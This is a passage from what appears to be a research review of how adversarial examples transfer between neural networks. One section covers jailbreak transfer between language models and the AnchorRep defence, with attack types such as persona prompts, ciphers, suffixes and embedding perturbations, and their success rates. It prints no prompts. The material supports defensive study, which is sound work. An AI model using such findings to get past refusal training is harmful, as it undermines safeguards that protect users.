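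The researchers could also test adversarial examples made on each original network against the stitched one. If an example made on the end network stops working once the front network replaces the early layers, the two networks probably respond differently in those layers. Repeating this at several cuts would show the depth at which the difference begins. Because a stitching map can change robustness by itself, each test would need a control that stitches the end network to its own early layers.

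The computation would be manageable. Twenty ResNet-18 networks form 190 pairs, and stitching each pair in both directions at eight layers requires 3,040 maps per objective. Balogh and Jelasity trained more than 3,000 maps for their 2023 paper, most of them with adversarial training, and report that each ordinary map took about half an hour on one graphics processor. At that rate, training the maps for one label-based objective would take about 63 days on a single processor, or about a week on nine.

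## Language models: representational similarity and the transfer of jailbreaks

Studies of image classifiers offer little direct evidence that networks with similar representations share adversarial examples. Two recent projects on language models report a clearer link, and both also deliberately changed how similar the models were. Both studied jailbreak prompts, which get past a model's refusal training.

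Transfer rates for jailbreaks are harder to interpret than those for images. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the predicted class differs from the label, but judging whether a jailbreak has produced something harmful and useful usually requires another language model. Jailbreaks also have no perturbation budget and can reword the whole request, so the first-order formula, which assumes a small change, does not apply.

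Transfer also depends heavily on the target's refusal training. In *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein et al., 2026), jailbreaks made on other models succeeded on Mistral-7B between 23% and 47% of the time, depending on the source, but never more than 5% of the time on Llama-3-8B. A high transfer rate can therefore mean that the target refuses too little, regardless of how similar it is to the source.

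### Similarity on harmless prompts

Angell, Brinkmann and He argue in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (ICLR, 2026) that jailbreaks transfer because models represent text in similar ways. They tested 20 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. An earlier version of the paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (June 2025), describes the experiments in detail.

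The researchers applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). Two quantities come from these scores:

strength on the source = average of the ten scores

success on the target = highest of the ten scores

The expected strength can differ widely from the highest score among ten answers. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, the expected strength is 0.2, but at least one of the ten answers scores 1 about 89% of the time. In the data, the scores of the same model's answers ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five.

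To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless instructions, so that the models' refusal of harmful ones would not affect the result. They recorded each model's activations at the last position of the prompt, 80% of the way through its layers, and linked each instruction to the 100 others with the nearest activations. The similarity of two models is a version of the Jaccard index, computed over all the links at once:

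similarity = (links present in both models) / (links present in either model)

If the two models share 44 of the 100 neighbours for a typical instruction, the similarity is 44 / 156, or 0.28. Unrelated representations would score about 0.005. In a February talk, Angell (2026) called CKA a comparable choice, but said the team had experimented only with the choice of layer.

The researchers measured transfer with the AUROC, which scores how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. It is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They averaged the values for the two directions of transfer.

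The AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it works on the target, not how many prompts transfer. Two targets could both have an AUROC of 1 even if 5% of the prompts worked on one and 50% on the other, as long as the prompts that worked were always the strongest on the source. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on the overall success rate, it removes much of the effect of the target's refusal training.

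### How strong the link is

No pair of models with high similarity had a low AUROC, but some pairs with low similarity had a high one. Angell described the correlation as loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and they form only 15 pairs. Three of the six are Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

The 2025 version gives no correlation coefficient and does not estimate how much of transfer each factor explains. The design makes the factors hard to separate because the AUROC already combines strength on the source with success on the target. The results show that strength on the source predicts success on the target more reliably when the two models are similar. The researchers chose the layer at 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, so the link would probably be somewhat weaker in a new set of models.

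Model families are a larger complication. Of the 190 possible pairs, 57 are within a family. Angell noted that these pairs tend to be more similar, perhaps because the models learnt from the same data or from one another. Developers may also train the models in a family to refuse in similar ways. Either could raise the AUROC even if similar representations don't cause jailbreaks to transfer, and Angell acknowledged that similarity might be a proxy for something else.

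A listener at the talk raised the related objection that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, but would respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence. The reply is a reasonable defence of the correlation, but high similarity on harmless prompts still cannot guarantee shared weaknesses.

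Angell and colleagues also found that persona-style jailbreaks, which use natural language, transferred far more often than ones that disguise the request in a cipher. They think natural language reaches representations the models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. A simpler possible explanation is that ciphers fail on a new target because it cannot decode them. In the talk, Angell showed that a model may misread a heavily disguised request and give a useless answer.

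### Training a source on its target's harmless answers

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained each source model to imitate its target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained it on 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its ability to refuse. The training data included none of the target's answers to harmful requests.

| Source model | Target it imitated | Change in similarity |
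|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 14B | Gemma-2 27B | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | rise of 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 7B | rise of 0.10 to 0.12 |

For the first pair, the number of shared neighbours rose from about 44 to 59 in 100. Similarity climbed sharply early in training and then levelled off. Transfer rose in all three pairs, at every level of source strength tested. The researchers show the size of these gains only in graphs.

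The measure of transfer here was the average success on the target of the jailbreaks that were strong on the source. In the first test, the prompts came from the fixed set of 10,329. Training changed only the source, so it could affect which prompts were selected but not how well each one worked on the target. Suppose 1,000 prompts are strong on the source and 400 of them work on the target. If the source then learns to resist 500 of the prompts that fail on the target, the measured success rises from 40% to 80%, even though no prompt has become more effective against the target. The rise is still useful evidence of similarity, because the source has become a better guide to the target's weaknesses.

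The second test does not have this limitation. The researchers made new jailbreaks on each source model before and after the training, and the ones made afterwards worked better on the target model.

Even so, the experiment does not show that similar representations caused the attacks to transfer. The training acted on the models' answers, and the representations changed as a consequence. The source's answers also became more like the target's, and this similarity in behaviour alone could explain why attacks transfer. The experiments of Ma and colleagues on image classifiers had the same problem.

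There is also a reason in principle to doubt that similar representations affect transfer independently. A jailbreak changes the input, which makes it a data-space attack in the terms of *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*. As in case A, the same jailbreaks would work on any two models that compute the same function. Similar representations can therefore matter only by making the functions similar, and testing the claim requires changing one kind of similarity while keeping the other fixed. Researchers could train a source model to match the target's answers while keeping representational similarity low, as Davari and colleagues did with CKA and accuracy in image classifiers.

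An easier control would be to train the source on a third model's answers and check whether transfer to the original target rises less. In the existing data, transfer and similarity followed different curves during training. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer reflects the whole model. The difference would also be expected if similarity at that layer did not cause transfer.

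### AnchorRep

Wertheizer and colleagues intervened in the opposite direction. Their defence, AnchorRep, pushes a model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of a second, unchanged model, the anchor. It trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, to reduce:

γ · CKA(defended model, anchor) + other terms

The CKA is computed at a layer halfway through each model, and γ sets its weight. The other terms push the model's activations on harmful prompts towards its refusal direction, the direction associated with refusing, and keep its behaviour on harmless text close to the original. For some models, a further term trains directly on refusals. Training uses 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks.

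The main test used 2,000 jailbreaks, 100 from each of 20 source models. The defence cut the success rate of these transferred attacks on Mistral from 36.6% to 1.1%. It also cut the rate to at most about 1% on the other four models, but most of these already had low rates. Llama-3's, for instance, fell from 2.5% to 1.1%.

The defence also reduced transfer from models other than the anchor. Jailbreaks made on Mistral's anchor, a Qwen model, succeeded on Mistral 47% of the time before the defence and 1% afterwards. For the 18 other sources, the rates ranged from 23% to 45% before and from 0% to 2.5% afterwards. On a second collection of harmful prompts, with jailbreaks from five sources, the success rate against Mistral fell from 11.8% to 2.0%.

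Ordinary performance changed little. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by at most 1.5 points, and none of the defended models produced garbled text on a set of 1,320 harmless prompts that sound suspicious. The rate of needless refusals on those prompts changed by between −7.7 and +6.2 percentage points. On another test, Vicuna's refusal rate rose by 12.8 points.

Wertheizer and colleagues also attacked the defended models directly, using five methods on each of the five models. The success rate fell in 21 of the 25 combinations and rose in none, but some attacks still often succeeded. Rewording requests worked on Llama-3 42% of the time, compared with 50% before the defense. Altering the numerical vectors for the input words, instead of the words themselves, worked between 40% and 88% of the time on the two largest models.

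### Lower CKA or general hardening?

The results on direct attacks suggest that AnchorRep made the models harder to attack in general. If it worked only by making Mistral less similar to the source models, attacks developed on the defended Mistral itself would succeed as often as before, because the source and target would be the same model. The defence also cut the success rate of attacks transferred between harmful requests within Mistral, from 51.3% to 1.8%. Similarity between models cannot explain this result, because the test involves only one model.

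The most direct evidence comes from Wertheizer and colleagues, who varied γ on Mistral and kept the other terms fixed. In the table, needless refusals are refusals of harmless prompts that sound suspicious.

| γ | Success of transferred attacks | CKA with anchor, harmful prompts | CKA with anchor, jailbreak prompts | Change in needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no CKA term) | 0.0% | 0.58 | 0.36 | +32.4 points |
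| 0.18 | 0.0% | 0.54 | 0.34 | +76.4 points |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1% | 0.28 | 0.35 | +4.1 points |
| 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.20 | 0.31 | +49.0 points |

Removing the CKA term did not cause any attacks to succeed, so lowering CKA was unnecessary for stopping transfer. On the jailbreak prompts, CKA was almost the same with the term at the chosen γ as without it. The term lowered CKA on plain harmful prompts, but the attacks did not use those prompts.

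In this experiment, the CKA term helped limit needless refusals. Undefended Mistral refused 22% of the harmless prompts. Without the CKA term, the defended version refused over half of them, and a model that refuses so much will resist jailbreaks too. With the chosen γ, the defended version refused 26%. Wertheizer and colleagues describe the CKA term as "a containment mechanism", which fits these results better than their claim that it is the core of the defence.

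They also report that the CKA term alone brings attack success close to zero at full strength. But at that strength the term damages the model's ordinary writing, and incoherent answers count as failed attacks. This result therefore also leaves unclear whether the attacks fail because similarity is lower or because the model is broken.

Results from other defences support the same interpretation. The researchers retrained four existing methods, none of which uses an anchor, and three of them cut transfer to Mistral to between 1.0% and 1.9%. AnchorRep's advantage over these three is that it does less damage to ordinary behaviour. They garbled between 10% and 34% of answers to harmless prompts, and two of them also increased needless refusals by at least 9.9 points.

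A better test of the CKA explanation would compare defended models that are equally hard to attack directly but differ in CKA with the source models. If CKA matters for transfer, the models with lower CKA should resist transferred attacks better. Transfer rates after the existing defence are too close to zero to show this pattern.

### Why the link looks stronger than in image classifiers

Before building AnchorRep, Wertheizer and colleagues correlated CKA with the success of transferred jailbreaks, averaging success over both directions of transfer for each pair of models. Within model families, the rank correlation was 0.91. Across families it was −0.34, so more similar models tended to share fewer jailbreaks. Three other similarity indices also gave positive correlations within families and negative ones across them. The negative correlation is a problem for AnchorRep, which is meant to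 stop attacks from unrelated models.

The correlation of 0.91 comes from 26 pairs and excludes Hermes-2, a Mistral relative. The researchers left it out because jailbreaks made on it transferred well to its relatives, but jailbreaks made on those relatives transferred poorly to it. With Hermes-2 included, the correlation is 0.78. The lower figure is fairer because similarity cannot explain this asymmetry, which makes the asymmetry evidence against similarity as a predictor.

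Differences between the families may account for much of the remaining correlation. Fifteen of the 26 pairs are Mistral relatives with a CKA of about 1.00, and the other 11 are Llama and Qwen–Yi pairs with lower values. If all the Mistral pairs also had higher transfer than the rest, the expected rank correlation would be about 0.73, even with no relation between CKA and transfer within either group.

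Fixing the target avoids this problem. Before the defence, jailbreaks from Mistral's six relatives succeeded on Mistral 36% of the time on average, and those from the 13 other models 34%. Across all 19 sources, the rank correlation between success and similarity is about 0.30, below the roughly 0.46 needed for statistical significance with that many sources. The similarity measure is one of the published indices, which compares how two models rank the distances between harmful prompts. This is one target and one kind of attack, but the result looks much like the inconsistent ones that Klause and Bunzel found for image classifiers.

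A wider range of models could still explain part of the difference between the two fields. The image networks' CKA scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05, while the language models' scores ran from 0.02 to about 1.00. A narrower range lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same. For example, if two quantities have a correlation of 0.8, cutting the spread of the first to a quarter, with the same slope and noise, lowers the correlation to about 0.32. But the pairs from different families also varied widely in similarity, and their correlation was negative.

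The definition of transfer probably matters more than the choice of index, since four indices agreed on the signs of the correlations within and across families. Raw success rates depend on how readily each target refuses as well as on similarity, and refusal varied widely. Jailbreaks from each source succeeded on NeuralChat, a Mistral relative, between 60% and 82% of the time. Jailbreaks can transfer well to a vulnerable target even from models unlike it, which would help to produce a negative correlation across families. Angell and colleagues used an AUROC measure that largely removes this effect, and they found a positive relationship.

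Refusal is also linked to the transfer of adversarial suffixes, strings added to the end of a prompt. Researchers at MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, reported in June 2026 that transfer correlates strongly with three properties: how strongly the original prompt activates the model's refusal direction, how far the suffix pushes the model away from that direction, and how large a shift it causes in other directions. Similarity in meaning between two prompts correlated only weakly with transfer between them. Comparing models by how they represent the choice between answering and refusing might therefore predict transfer better than an index based on all their activations.

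## What shared training data and shared weights do to each measure

Two language models from one family often share training data, starting weights or both, and either could explain why the same jailbreaks work on them. Shared data could also explain why attacks transfer between the 69 image classifiers that Hwang and colleagues compared, because all of them were trained on ImageNet. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of shared data and shared weights by varying the training data or by building one network from another.

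### Separate halves of one dataset

Szegedy and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2013. They split MNIST's 60,000 training digits in half and trained two fully connected networks of different sizes on one half. They trained a third network, with the same design as one of the first two, on the other half. For each network, they altered test digits by the smallest amount that fooled it, then tried the altered digits on the other two networks. The average change was about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeated the test with every change enlarged to 0.1.

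| Source and target | Smallest change that fools the source | Change enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same half, different design | 26.2% and 6.3% | 98% and 96% |
| Different halves, same design | 5.9% and 8.2% | 43% and 27% |
| Different halves, different design | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of about the same size | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

The figures are the target's error rates, with two values where the attack ran in both directions. With the enlarged changes, training the two networks on separate halves of the data cut the error rate from about 97% to between 22% and 50%. A difference in design had no consistent effect. Even between networks trained on different halves, the attacks caused at least eight times as many errors as noise did. So networks with no training images in common can still share many weaknesses, presumably because both halves contain the same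 kind of digits.

With the smallest changes, the effect of shared data is much less clear. One of the two same-half rates, 6.3%, falls within the 5.1% to 8.2% range of the rates across halves. The experiment also used only three networks, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

### Varying the overlap in steps

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied the overlap more finely. They trained each network on half of a dataset's classes, using half of its images. They varied how many classes the source and target had in common and, within those classes, whether 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images were the same. The training sets stayed the same size, so a larger overlap didn't mean more data. The source and target always had the same architecture.

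They attacked with up to 1,000 steps of PGD and measured transfer as the drop in the target's accuracy on test images from the shared classes. They expected this drop to grow with both kinds of overlap.

| Dataset | Correlation of transfer with shared images | Correlation of transfer with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
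| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Transfer rose clearly with shared images on the two datasets with 100 classes, but not on the two with ten. The CIFAR-100 correlations come from 25 combinations of class and image overlap, so they must exceed about 0.40 in absolute value to be statistically significant. The correlation of 0.81 is well above this threshold, but the correlation of −0.31 could be due to chance.

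Richards and colleagues say they do not know what causes the irregular pattern. The number of images per class may be partly responsible. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST have at least 5,000 training images per class, so networks trained on separate samples may learn nearly the same things. CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet have about a tenth as many, so what a network learns can depend more on the particular sample. But the 2013 MNIST result counts against this explanation, because MNIST also has thousands of images per class and training on separate samples greatly reduced transfer.

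The attack may have added to the irregularity. Its ℓ∞ budget was 0.3, which on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 is more than nine times the 8/255 used for SAT. Changes that large could cause many errors whatever the two networks have in common. In addition, a network that shares only two classes with the source is tested on only those classes, so its result depends heavily on which two they are. The results did vary more between runs when the overlap was small.

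The researchers then modified PGD to ignore a random subset of the source model's classes at each step and average the resulting changes. With this attack, the number of shared classes had little effect on transfer on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and transfer rose steadily with the share of training images the models had in common. Ordinary PGD had apparently relied on classes that only the source model was trained on.

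### No classes in common

Even networks with no classes in common can share weaknesses. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer…*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones and gave 15 each to the source and target networks. In an easier division, related groups were split between the networks, with house cats in the source's classes and big cats in the target's. In a harder one, the source had all the dogs and the target had all the cats.

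An attacker cannot directly target a class that the source has never learnt. The researchers therefore ran ordinary images of the source's classes through the target and recorded its classifications. If the target often classified lizards as snakes, they altered an image to resemble a lizard to the source, hoping that the target would classify it as a snake. The attack perturbed images within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 to change the source's intermediate activations. The table gives averages over six target networks.

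| Division | Class imitated on the source | Class wanted from the target | Any error | Wanted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Spaniel | Any dog | 75.4% | 69.2% |
| Easier | Small vehicle | Large vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Easier | Boat | Large vehicle | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| Harder | Train | Large vehicle | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| Harder | Insect | Spider | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| Harder | Boat | Large vehicle | 48.0% | 6.3% |

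The high rates for the intended class are good evidence of shared features, because a random choice among 15 classes would rarely match it. The boat attacks, however, caused errors on at least about half the images, but very few of those errors were the intended class. An untargeted transfer rate of 60% can therefore occur even when the target does not respond to the altered features as the source does.

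The rates also depended heavily on the attack. With the same networks, attacking the source's output instead of its intermediate activations reduced the error rate for the spaniel attack from 75.4% to 27.6%, and the rate of predicting the attacker's intended class from 69.2% to 13.8%.

Both divisions used ImageNet photographs, so the source and target could still have learnt from pictures of a similar style. Another test used sources trained on ImageNet and targets trained on Places365, a separate collection of scenes. Average error rates over 20 pairs of related classes ranged from 76% to 95%. An attack that imitated a mountain tent made the targets predict "campsite" 59.5% of the time.

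### Retraining the source

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, tested whether networks trained on the same data share nearly all their weaknesses, as might be expected given that networks trained on different data can share some. They trained 102 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, and used two as sources and 100 as targets. For each of 100 images, they made 100 adversarial examples on each source, paired them by attack settings, and checked whether both examples in a pair had the same result on a target.

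The results agreed in 80% of untargeted cases and 82% of targeted ones, but most of that agreement came from examples that did not fool any network. When the researchers excluded these examples, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted cases and 14% for targeted ones.

Neither pair of figures is easy to interpret alone, because one counts shared failures as agreement and the other excludes them. If the second calculation excluded every case in which both examples failed, the untargeted figures imply that both examples worked in about 7% of cases, only one worked in 20%, and neither worked in 73%. Each source would then have succeeded about 17% of the time on average. Two sources with that success rate would both succeed in only 3% of cases if their successes were independent. The retrained sources therefore succeeded together more often than expected by chance, but one source's success was still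 a poor guide to the other's.

This suggests less similarity than the typical transfer rate of 69% that Hwang and colleagues found between copies of ResNet-50 trained from different seeds. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the gap. Katzir and Elovici chose an attack that follows the source model's decision boundary and stops very close to it, while PGD often ends well beyond it. When an example is that close to the boundary, a small shift in the boundary from one training run to the next is enough to stop it from transferring.

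The transfer rate depended more on the image than on the perturbation. In an earlier run with one source, the average transfer rate was 36%. The standard deviation of the rate was 0.45 over all the adversarial examples but averaged 0.19 among those made from the same image. Two studies that test the same networks on different images could therefore report quite different rates.

The same researchers also made adversarial examples on a convolutional network trained on MNIST. These fooled retrained copies of that network only 8% of the time on average, but they fooled random forests trained on the same digits 74% of the time. Because the forests were easier to fool, using the transfer rate as a measure of similarity would put the network closer to a random forest than to its own copies.

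### Why the same data can produce the same weaknesses

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that shared weaknesses come from patterns in the data. Images contain faint patterns, called non-robust features, that help predict the class but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses these features misleads the networks that learned them.

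To test whether such patterns are useful, they altered each training image slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a particular wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. If the rule was to turn dogs into cats, for example, every dog picture received a small perturbation and the label "cat", which looks wrong to a person. New networks trained only on these pictures still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 10% by chance. Learning from the visible content would have led them to the wrong classes, so the networks must have learnt from the perturbations.

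The researchers then trained five architectures on images altered in this way with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on the ordinary test set, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of that architecture. This fits the idea that attacks transfer between architectures that pick up the same faint patterns. But five architectures is a small sample, and an architecture that learns faint patterns well from any source might score high on both test accuracy and transfer rate. If the relationship reflects similarity between particular pairs, the ranking of architectures should change when the test is repeated with a different source architecture.

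Networks trained on the same images can still learn different features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image. They describe these features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. Two classifiers may therefore share weaknesses both because they learnt from labels and because they saw the same images. The fall in SAT between ResNet-50 networks with different training regimes is consistent with this.

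### Detecting a reused network

The networks compared so far were trained independently. A developer can also adapt an existing network or train a new one to imitate it. To detect unauthorised reuse, researchers need a measure that distinguishes similarity caused by these practices from similarity that independently trained networks also have.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *ModelDiff*, compare how strongly two networks react to the same perturbations. They start with ordinary images and make an adversarial version of each on one of the networks. For each pair of images they measure how far a network's output moves, using the cosine distance between its two outputs. The list of these distances is the network's decision distance vector:

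similarity = cos( distances for network 1 , distances for network 2 )

This works even when the networks have different classes, because each network's outputs are compared only with its own. A flower classifier adapted from an ImageNet network can still react strongly to the same perturbations as the original. Raw scores need a baseline because distances are never negative, so even unrelated networks can have a high cosine. Two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, would have a cosine of about 0.75.

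The researchers compared each of 144 reused pairs with 71 reference pairs, each made by replacing one of its two networks with an unrelated one. They counted a detection as correct only if the reused pair scored higher than all 71. ModelDiff correctly detected 91.7% of the reused pairs.

| How the second network was made | Correct, ModelDiff | Correct, cosine of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for another task | 100% | 100% |
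| Some weights removed, then fine-tuned | 100% | 100% |
| Weights stored with less precision | 100% | 100% |
| Same design, trained to match outputs and features | 100% | 50% |
| Different design, trained on outputs only | 0% | Not applicable |

The last column is a simple representational measure, the average cosine between the two networks' last convolutional activations on ordinary images. It works well when the new network inherits the original's weights, probably because the neurons keep their roles, and less well when the new network has learnt to imitate the original. Unlike CKA, it compares activations neuron by neuron, so we cannot infer from the 50% how CKA would perform.

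ModelDiff's failures are all in the last row, where 12 networks had learnt the original's answers but had a different architecture. Some of the reference networks shared the original's architecture, and that similarity may have outweighed the learnt answers.

### Adversarial examples chosen to reveal ancestry

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, could detect such imitation across architectures by choosing the examples more carefully. They call an adversarial example conferrable if it transfers to networks derived from the source but not to independent ones. Most of the derived networks had new weights and had learnt from labels supplied by the source, while the independent ones had learnt from the correct labels. The score is:

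conferrability = (share of derived networks fooled) × (1 − share of independent networks fooled)

A network counts as fooled only if it gives the same wrong class as the source. The researchers trained 18 derived and 18 independent networks on CIFAR-10, searched for perturbations with a high score across them, and tested the resulting examples on new networks. With perturbations of at most 0.01, the examples fooled 85% of derived networks and 42% of independent ones, for a score of 0.49. With a limit of 0.15, the rates rose to 98% and 75%, but the score fell to 0.24 because the examples distinguished the two kinds less well.

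In a test with a perturbation budget of 0.025, every derived network scored higher than every independent one. An older method, which uses examples near the source's boundary but doesn't select them in this way, barely separated the two groups, with success rates of 17.6% and 16.3%.

The 42% is striking because the researchers had chosen examples meant not to fool independent networks. They attribute it to classes that are easy to confuse, such as cats and dogs, and to weaknesses that networks trained on the same dataset tend to share. Independent networks trained on CINIC, which adds ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10's classes, gave the source's wrong answers much less often, which supports the second explanation. CINIC networks trained on the source's labels gave those answers even more often than derived networks trained on CIFAR-10. The transfer rate among independent networks thus depended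 on shared images, but labels inherited from the source raised it even when the images changed.

A low transfer rate does not rule out that one network learnt from another, because adversarial training can lower the rate. At a perturbation budget of 0.025, networks adversarially trained on the source's labels gave the same wrong answers as the source only 15% of the time, while ordinary independent networks did so more than half the time.

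### How CKA responds to data and ancestry

CKA responds to training data when the data change the main relations among inputs. In the ReSi benchmark, it perfectly separated groups of ResNet-18 networks that had learnt from different labels or different shortcuts. Those differences are much larger than that between two random halves of one dataset, so the result does not show how CKA responds to the smaller change. Bansal and colleagues successfully stitched networks trained on separate images, but this does not show that CKA between such networks is high, because stitching can succeed where CKA is low.

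Models that share weights tend to have a high CKA with each other, as the fine-tuned Llama models did. But a high CKA is weak evidence of shared weights, because some independently developed language models scored about as high. Lukas and colleagues avoid this problem by generating adversarial examples with a method that penalises similarities independent networks also have.

CKA also depends on the images used to compute it, even when the networks' weights stay the same. Suppose network A represents shape and colour, network B represents shape and texture, and network C represents only colour, with each property as one uncorrelated feature. On a test set where shape has a variance of 1 and the other two have a variance of 0.25, CKA is 0.94 between A and B and 0.24 between A and C. On another test set, where shape has a variance of 0.25 and the other two have a variance of 1, CKA is 0.06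 between A and B and 0.97 between A and C, so the network most similar to A is now C instead of B.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) describes a way to check for this in real vision models. It computes the similarity of every pair of models on one dataset, repeats this on another, and correlates the two sets of scores. A correlation near 1 means that pairs relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other, even if all the scores rise or fall. The paper repeats the calculation for many pairs of datasets and concludes that the training objective drives how consistent the similarities are.

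This check varies only the test images, so it cannot show what a different training set does. Klabunde and colleagues' comparison of robust networks changed the training set and the test images together, so it is hard to say why on ImageNet the networks' similarity on ordinary images rose with robustness, but on the smaller datasets it mostly did not.

### Reference networks as a control

Shared training data and shared ancestry can both raise a transfer rate, so the rate for one pair of networks is hard to interpret without rates for other pairs. Testing whether network B derives from network A requires reference networks with B's architecture, trained independently from scratch on the same images with the correct labels and to about the same accuracy. If A's adversarial examples fool these networks as often as they fool B, the rate is not evidence of copying. The reference networks must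 also be as robust as B, because adversarial training can lower a derived network's transfer rate below that of an unrelated one.

Testing a claim that two architectures lead to similar solutions requires training each one several times on the same sample and on separate samples, with the same recipe throughout. Comparing the architectures across separate samples removes the effect of having seen the same images, but not the effect of having learned from the same kind of data. Comparing copies of one architecture trained on the same sample shows how much similarity to expect when only the starting weights differ.

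Researchers can then use the same networks to test CKA on at least two sets of test images and transfer at several budgets.
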